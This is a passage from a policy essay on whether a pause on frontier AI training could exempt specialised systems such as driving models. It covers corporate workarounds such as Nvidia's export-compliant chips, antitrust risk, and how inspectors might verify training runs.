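NHTSA tightened the truck category in September 2026. From model year 2030, a third row of seats will no longer help a vehicle qualify as a truck, and an off-road vehicle will have to meet all four of the measurements for ground clearance and approach angles, according to National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead*. The agency expects this to move many crossovers and minivans back into the car category. The change will correct a problem that dates from the 1970s, when the categories were created.

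NHTSA is not neutral here, because stories about distorted designs help to justify the same rule, which also lowers the average fuel economy required by 2031 from about 50 miles per gallon to 34.9. In The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers*, the Department of Transportation says the new categories will "eliminate the incentive" to alter designs to change how vehicles are classified, but carmakers may find new features that qualify.

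The truck category resembles an exemption for specialised AI because companies can add features to qualify for either. The main difference is that officials had to write general criteria for millions of vehicles a year, whereas there are few enough frontier-sized training runs for them to examine each one.

### Chips just below the export limit

Nvidia's response to American export controls is closer to the AI case. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then developed versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. According to Fortune (2023), these chips exchanged data at less than 600 gigabytes per second, the rate at which the ban applied. The government had chosen that measure because fast connections let many chips work together in a data centre.

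Despite the restriction, DeepSeek used one of the new chips, the H800, to train the models that alarmed American investors in early 2025, Quartz reports. The US government banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia developed three more chips that complied with the new limits. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* notes that the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked its sale. If officials took that long to close a loophole in a six-month pause on AI training, the pause would already be over.

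Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" to let China do AI, she would control its export "the very next day", according to TweakTown. Yet one of the three new chips, the H20, was still on sale in China after DeepSeek's success. Officials can threaten to restrict every redesigned chip, but each rule change takes time and gives companies a new limit to design around.

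Nvidia complied with the rules openly, so its case is evidence about designing around a limit, not about cheating. It suggests that developers would soon learn to get more from a permitted training run. An AI developer might also adjust faster than Nvidia did, because changing a training run doesn't require a new chip. But Nvidia wanted to keep a whole national market, and a company with profitable driving or advertising work may have less reason to work as hard to design around a temporary pause.

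### Reorganising units

Some rules, such as California's SB 53 and Anthropic's framework, depend on the developer's revenue as well as on the work itself. A large company could try to escape such a rule by moving its frontier research into a subsidiary with no revenue. SB 53 guards against this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

Studies of other size limits give mixed results. Ito and Sallee cite research finding that livestock businesses shrank to stay below the size at which stricter rules applied, and suggestive evidence that companies did the same to avoid a securities law. But research on the Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms from some pollution rules, found no evidence that firms changed size to escape them. Firms instead moved to counties where the stricter rules didn't apply. Frontier developers could similarly train in a country outside the pause.

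A firm with both products and frontier research could also move its frontier researchers into an exempt unit. Google's language researchers might join Waymo, or xAI's might join Tesla. Some of these researchers would actually work on driving, but other moves would prepare the firm to relabel a general model as driving software, because that label is more plausible when a driving company trains the model.

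A company gains nothing by reorganising if the rule applies to each training run regardless of who performs it. Under the MIRI draft, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the ceiling whether Google, Waymo or a new subsidiary carries it out. Companies would therefore probably reorganise mainly where a rule has a revenue test or exempts named organisations. Drafters can remove most of the incentive by counting related companies together.

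### Asking for wider exemptions

A company could legally lobby for a wider exemption instead of breaking the rule. The exemption would benefit a few companies that know exactly what they want, while the added risk would be spread across everyone else. Firms with both products and frontier research would be especially persuasive because they could point to patients and passengers who would benefit.

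A company's most persuasive request would probably be to train a newer general-purpose parent model so that it can fix a safety fault in its driving software. If officials agreed, they would permit a new frontier model for the sake of safer cars. The company could be sincere, so officials would find the request harder to refuse than an obvious attempt at evasion.

Fuel-economy rules again give some evidence of how exemptions grow. NHTSA's 2025 proposal describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced adjustments for air conditioning and for equipment whose fuel savings laboratory tests did not measure, such as systems that switch off the engine when a car stops. Manufacturers adopted the equipment widely, although its benefits on the road were uncertain. Similarly, an exemption for AI "safety features" would give companies a reason to add such features to models they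 already wanted to train.

Nvidia later showed that companies can also win permission by bargaining. Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration signalled in July 2025 that it would license sales of the H20 to China as part of a trade truce, and then agreed on a 15% cut for the government. Analysts told the magazine they considered the arrangement a one-off. In January 2026, however, the Commerce Department issued a rule on sales of the more powerful H200 and equivalent chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Governments may relax security limits for reasons unrelated to security, and Article IV of the MIRI draft would leave room for the same kind of bargaining over driving exemptions.

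### Supporting a pause that binds rivals more

A company might support a pause if it expected competitors to lose more. Which companies a pause favours depends on its wording. If the rule stops only models more capable than the best one on sale, the leader has to wait while others catch up. If the rule allows training but requires expensive audits and security, small companies may be unable to afford these requirements while the leaders can.

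In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023), software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis criticized the 2023 letter for helping the companies that were behind. GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, so a pause on anything "more powerful than GPT-4" mainly targeted OpenAI. Many of the letter's signatories worked for companies that could use the six months to catch up. Spinellis argued that people who truly wanted to reduce the risk would have set a much lower threshold, so that the pause covered those companies too. He also thought they should have asked for a longer pause, because democracies could not pass the letter's proposed regulations in six months.

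He doesn't name Musk, but the charge fits Musk better than almost anyone. X.AI was about two weeks old when the letter came out and had no model that a pause would have stopped. It released the first version of Grok more than seven months later, in November 2023. The letter wasn't meant to stop Tesla's driving software either. A six-month pause would thus have had very little effect on Musk's companies, but it would have held back OpenAI, which he had helped to found and then left.

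However, Musk had warned about advanced AI for years before he had a chatbot to sell, and he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015. A sincere belief can also suit someone's business, and outsiders cannot measure how much each motive influenced his decision to sign.

Even if Musk had signed purely to delay OpenAI, the letter's argument would be no weaker, because whether GPT-4's successors were dangerous depended on the models. Many other signatories, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, were academics with no rival product. Spinellis himself accepts that the letter correctly identifies several risks, although he thinks they are no more serious than those of fossil fuels.

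Motive is still a reason to read a proposal's thresholds closely, to ask who would fall just outside them, and not to rely on a company's voluntary promise once its interests change. Spinellis's suggestion of a lower threshold is useful whatever anyone's motives were. The MIRI draft sets one well below the existing frontier, so it would not let anyone catch up with the leader by training a larger model.

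### What the companies did in 2026

When Amodei called for a slower pace of frontier development on 12 September 2026, Musk and Sam Altman joined the call the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. By then all three ran frontier laboratories that a slowdown could affect, so they potentially had more to lose than Musk did when he signed in 2023, when he was starting from nothing.

Critics suspected a different advantage. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request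 for an exemption "a ruse".

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. It calls for each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, maintain an internal verification team, accept an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter essay, points out that the frontier laboratories already had such arrangements, and that the accord suggests eventually making them law. If that happened, smaller developers would have to build systems that the signatories already had.

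The accord is consistent with this suspicion, but it could also be explained more simply by a government that didn't want strict rules. As the essay acknowledges, several of the companies had asked for binding federal oversight earlier that month, and the accord requires less than they had publicly demanded. It also contains no pause and no exemption for specialised systems, so Google and Meta gave up little by signing it, and their signing is almost no evidence of how either would behave under a pause.

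Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model, though critics doubt how much of a sacrifice the delay was. Google took part in talks about pacing. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Talking to rivals is a much smaller step than stopping work on Gemini. If a firm with both products and frontier research gave up a frontier training run while its competitors continued, that would be much stronger evidence that it accepted the case for a pause.

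### Why companies can't simply agree on what to stop

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in California over those talks against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI business. As Stan explains, the complaint alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. The consumers want three times their damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

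The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It contains no leaked emails or secret minutes. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The consumers argue that the executives therefore knew the legal risk and went ahead. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. By 27 October SpaceXAI was trying to separate itself from the case and move the dispute to arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026).

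The law firm Holland & Knight explains why such a case is a serious risk. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" could fall into the stricter category, where a good safety reason would probably not save it. A joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some protection, but only part of what a pacing agreement would need.

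An agreement about exemptions could make the problem worse. Suppose Alphabet and OpenAI agreed to stop training chatbots but to continue training driving models. They would be deciding together which products could improve, and Alphabet would keep far more of its business than OpenAI would. Small companies could complain that the two had written the exemptions to suit their own products. No court has ruled on such an agreement, so this is a prediction of what plaintiffs would argue.

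*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. Officials have mostly replied that existing law is enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement under which companies can share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement would help laboratories warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

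Each company can still choose to slow down. Alphabet could stop training Gemini and keep developing Waymo's software without breaking antitrust law, provided it made the decision alone. But a company acting alone can't be sure its rivals will follow, and the 2023 letter was meant to remove that competitive pressure.

A pause imposed by law would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. Alphabet, Tesla and Amazon could therefore jointly ask Congress to exempt driving from a pause, but privately agreeing on the same exemption would carry much greater legal risk.

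## Whether exempt work can be told from banned work

A law that exempted driving from a pause would need inspectors who could confirm that a training run declared as driving work was for driving. Some companies would have a reason to mislabel their work, and even an honest company might train a driving model that learns much more than driving. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions. It lists what a verifier might have to confirm, including the properties of a training run, the computing resources it used, test results and the model's later uses.

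### What an inspector would need to see

Training data is the clearest first sign of whether a project is exempt. Driving systems train mostly on road video, sensor readings and steering records, while chatbots train on books, websites and computer code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that officials should log and review training data, and notes that developers already classify and filter data when they build models.

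Nobody could watch it all. An inspector who watched 50,000 hours of video for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about 28 years, so inspectors would have to take samples or rely on software. If a share q of the archive is not driving data, a random sample of n items includes at least one such item with probability:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of the items are of the kind inspectors are looking for, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the share is 0.01%, the chance is only 3%, and inspectors would need to sample about 30,000 items to raise it back to 95%.

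Missing 1% of the training data matters more in a larger run. If the computation is spread evenly over the data, 1% of a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half of what the MIRI draft lets anyone use without permission. In a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is more than it took to pretrain GPT-3, so very large exempt runs need much closer inspection. Inspectors also can't treat all text as suspicious, since Waymo's researchers trained EMMA partly on written descriptions of road scenes.

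The training code shows what the model takes in, what it produces and which errors the training corrects. Much of it would look the same for a chatbot, because developers of exempt models and chatbots both use transformers. Inspectors also have to confirm that the code they read is the code that ran, which they can do by rerunning a small part of the declared work on other chips and comparing the results. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares this to cryptocurrency, where checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. A match confirms the developer's declaration, but the declared model may still be general-purpose.

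Inspectors can estimate total computation from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, then compare it with the electricity used. This can expose a run larger than the developer declared. Total computation alone doesn't show what the model was trained to do, but it is more useful when combined with the model's size. Planners like the one Baniodeh and colleagues trained are far smaller than language models that use the same computation, so inspectors would have reason to question a "planner" as large as a language model. This size difference may not hold for driving models that learn from video.

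Developers normally save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints. If evaluators test these during training, they can see whether general abilities are growing early enough for training to be stopped. But they may miss an ability that appears late, or one that the developer adds afterwards through post-training.

Testing the finished model is the most direct way to check whether it qualifies for the exemption, because tests can show whether it does anything besides drive. But a model that outputs only steering commands can't answer a chemistry question, even if it has learned some chemistry. Evaluators could give it a small, fixed amount of training on text and see whether it learns faster than a similar model with random parameters. If it doesn't, it probably has little general knowledge. Even a careful test can miss something, so a clean result lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate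 it.

With this evidence, inspectors could easily tell a lane-keeping network from a chatbot. They would have more trouble with something like the Waymo World Model, which Waymo built on a general-purpose model because that model had learned from so much besides roads. Even if inspectors established exactly what such a model is, they might not know whether the exemption covers it, so the law would need a rule for these cases.

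### One driving run under the MIRI draft

Suppose an ordinary car maker owns 512 H100 chips, worth about $16 million, and wants to train a driving model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The training would take about four weeks at 40% of the chips' top speed. The run would be below the MIRI draft's ceiling but large enough to need approval.

The car maker first has to place its chips under supervision. The draft requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the government has declared to the agreement's technical body. The government has 120 days to gather these clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. The car maker still owns its chips. Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to stay where they are, but some smaller clusters may have to move into them, and their owners would then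 use the chips remotely. Moving chips later requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

Before training starts, the company reports how many FLOP it plans to use and gives officials supervised access to all its code and data. The officials may not take data or storage devices away. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the facility and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, the "AI Technique Whitelist". Either country can refuse consent or demand changes. Engineers who have invented a better way to compress video have to leave it out of the code until the technical body adds it to the list.

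The technical body also approves in advance a set of small changes the engineers can make during the run. It can ask for checkpoints and the final model. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The order can apply to a whole class of runs, so the car maker might have to stop because of something inspectors found at another company.

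The direct cost would be modest. If the chips last five years, waiting six weeks for approval wastes at most about $370,000 of their value. Meanwhile, the company could use them for small experiments below the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, which 512 H100s take nearly 14 hours to reach. It would probably worry more about showing its methods to two governments that may want to help its competitors, and about footage that includes number plates and pedestrians' faces. A company that retrained every month, using 2 × 10²² FLOP each time, would need twelve approvals a year from each country. An exemption that created a presumption of approval would help such a company more than permission for one enormous run.

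The draft's definitions might even reach parked cars. They count chips designed mainly for AI as AI chips, even if those chips only run finished models, and they count chips in one place as a cluster. The driving computer that Tesla introduced in 2019 performs about 144 trillion eight-bit operations per second. The draft measures capacity by multiplying operations by the number of bits, and sets the limit for an unmonitored cluster at 253,440:

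144 × 8 = 1,152 for each car

253,440 ÷ 1,152 = 220 cars

Under a literal reading, a factory car park with 221 of these cars would need monitoring, and delivering one to a customer could count as a chip transfer. The drafters surely don't intend this. They leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, and a sentence there about chips installed in vehicles would solve the problem.

### Why exemptions make chip monitoring harder

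The MIRI draft proposes monitoring chips with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mainly to distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange corrections to the parameters, whereas groups answering users' questions exchange little data. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs very inefficient and leave most inference unaffected. Scher says this research is at an early stage and the method might fail if developers get better at training over slow connections.

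A driving exemption would prevent inspectors from using this method wherever exempt training happens, because training a large driving model requires the same fast connections as training a chatbot. Inspectors at an inference-only site have to find out whether anyone is training. Where training is allowed, they also have to find out what the company is training, which requires all the evidence described above. A government could limit the extra work by confining exempt training to a few declared sites.

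Chip monitoring can't detect training on chips that officials don't know about, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains. A driving exemption would make little difference here, because someone with a secret data centre has no need to claim that the work is for driving. The largest sites would be hard to hide because they use so much power. According to Scher, one H100 uses about as much as an average home, so a cluster of 50,000 uses as much as a town. He is less confident about finding small clusters.

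Inspection would also become more intrusive if developers created a catastrophically dangerous model before the pause. *The Closing Window* (2026), which sets out a similar plan for restraining AI development, would permit inference on existing systems on the grounds that they aren't that dangerous. If a more dangerous model existed, officials would also have to monitor its use, including on small clusters that could run it. A car company that had stopped training and only ran simulators might then have to accept inspectors too.

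### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause", which would rely much less on inspecting individual runs. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the researchers, told the science magazine Nautilus that the inference-only chips would restrict some operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also design them to run only approved models. The pause would last perhaps ten years.

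The researchers think governments could enforce this because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of them point out that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the most advanced chip-printing machines and depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Governments would still have to find and register existing chips, then phase them out as the new ones arrived. The three concede that a pause might not last unless the census of those chips is complete enough.

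Their article does not mention driving or medical imaging, but a chip that can't efficiently perform the operations needed to train a chatbot can't efficiently train a driving or imaging model either. Once the old chips were gone, Waymo and the hospital group could run their existing models but would struggle to train large new ones. They might get access to what the article calls "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites with training-capable chips for declared, transparent research. A driving company could apply, but it would have to persuade someone that developing a commercial product counts as research.

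In practice, the proposal would mostly spare small vision models, at least while suitable chips lasted, but not large driving models. Training the tumour detector, which needs 10²⁰ FLOP, would take about three days on a single H100. The researchers accept that officials may be unable to detect someone training a small model on one computer, and they are not trying to prevent it.

Some inference-only chips would create a further problem for cars, because manufacturers can build an approved model's parameters into the circuits. This makes the chip more efficient, but the model can't be changed afterward. Tesla carried out its 2023 Autopilot recall by sending the cars new software. If a fault lay in parameters built into the chip, a mechanic would have to replace the chip in every car. To avoid this, car makers would need inference-only chips that could load a corrected model, and somewhere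 to train it.

William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley and another of the researchers, argues that cheating would have to be enormous to matter. He told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and that a company would find it very hard to disguise such an effort as other work. His argument is persuasive if inference is the only large-scale work permitted, but weaker if a company can openly spend months training a driving model on 100,000 chips, because that run would look much more like frontier training. The preserves would therefore have to be small, or inspectors would need to examine every large run inside them. The hardwired pause is easier to enforce mainly because it rules out most large-scale training, including that of specialised systems.

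### Rules for a run, a company or an activity

Existing powers to stop AI give drafters little guidance on this choice. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines forty laws and other instruments and records what each one can halt. It lists the EU AI Act's power as applying to the AI system, and finds that California's 2025 frontier law contains no power to halt anything. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop illegal output and correct the problem, for example by further training. A pause that banned all post-training could therefore prevent providers from making a correction those rules require.

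A rule that applies to individual training runs, like MIRI's, suits a firm with both products and frontier research. Alphabet would stop training Gemini but could still seek approval for Waymo's next planner. But inspectors would have to understand every large run.

A rule that covers a whole company is much easier to check. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computation for inference for outside users, so inspectors would treat any training as a violation. But if the rule applied to all of Alphabet, Waymo would have to stop training too. It might also have to stop testing its software in simulation, because that is inference for Waymo's own use. Internal safety evaluations might have to stop for the same reason. The AI Futures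 Project regards the option as a stopgap, and these disruptions might be tolerable for a few weeks.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would base the rule on activities. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move staff and chips from that research into running models for customers, developing new applications or making automated research safer. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would limit any intervention to activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. The policy would then intend for companies to make moves such as transferring Gemini's researchers to Waymo. But officials would need to know what thousands of researchers and AI agents were working on, which is harder to observe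 than whether a chip is being used for training.

| Rule applies to | What inspectors must establish | Effect on Alphabet | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each training run | Size and content of the run | Gemini stops; Waymo needs approval for large runs | New frontier Claude models stop |
| The whole company | Whether any chip is training | Gemini and Waymo both stop | All training stops |
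| Risky research activities | What staff and AI agents work on | Resources move to Waymo and other products | Resources move to serving customers and safety work |

A government could combine the first two rules by requiring Alphabet to use most of its data centres only for inference and letting Waymo train at one separate, declared site. Inspectors could then concentrate on that site. This would be harder with Tesla, because its Cortex 2 cluster supports both vehicles and humanoid robots.

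Companies might not stay within the rule's boundary. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes supervision by contract as a first step towards legislation, warns that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. It suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. This would put more pressure on Anthropic than on Google or Amazon, which own data centres and have plenty of other income. Google and Amazon would also help apply that pressure, because they invest in Anthropic and provide its cloud services.

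### Exemptions in three earlier cases

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. After the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists resumed most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the expected danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them.

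The scientists defined the pause by the materials an experiment used, so a colleague could tell whether it was covered without asking about its purpose. Drafters of an AI pause could copy this by defining exempt runs by their data, outputs and isolation from the internet. But materials reveal less about an AI model, which can learn dangerous skills from large amounts of ordinary text. An AI pause would also involve commercial rivals. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success but argues that such rivals rarely hold back in the way scientific ones sometimes can.

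The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, but still allowed large engineering projects. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other country could measure each one separately, and that country could send observers with instruments if the total exceeded 150 kilotons. By the same reasoning, a government could allow a driving company more total training if inspectors can measure every run. The two treaties did not enter into force until December 1990, after the governments agreed on better ways to measure explosions, so drafters of a pause should not assume that verification will be ready when they sign.

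Seismographs can detect a large nuclear explosion in another country, but a training run sends out no comparable signal, so AI inspectors would depend far more on access to the site. They would have one advantage, which is that tests might show that a driving model can't do what a frontier model does, whereas a nuclear explosive built for peaceful use could also be used as a weapon.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. Officials could make an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects and later let 10 of them resume. The other 11, eight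 on influenza and three on MERS, could not receive federal money until the pause ended in December 2017.

Some of the research affected by the 2014 pause was meant to protect people. MERS researchers, for example, wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test vaccines and drugs on them, but the adaptation made the virus more harmful to mice. Because officials eventually released nearly half the projects from the pause, a government that pauses AI training should have reviewers ready from the first day, especially for safety fixes to driving systems. The 2014 pause was easier to enforce because the government was paying for the research and already had descriptions of it in grant applications. The government could only ask privately funded laboratories to join. Frontier developers and car makers mostly pay for their own training runs, so withholding grants would not stop them.
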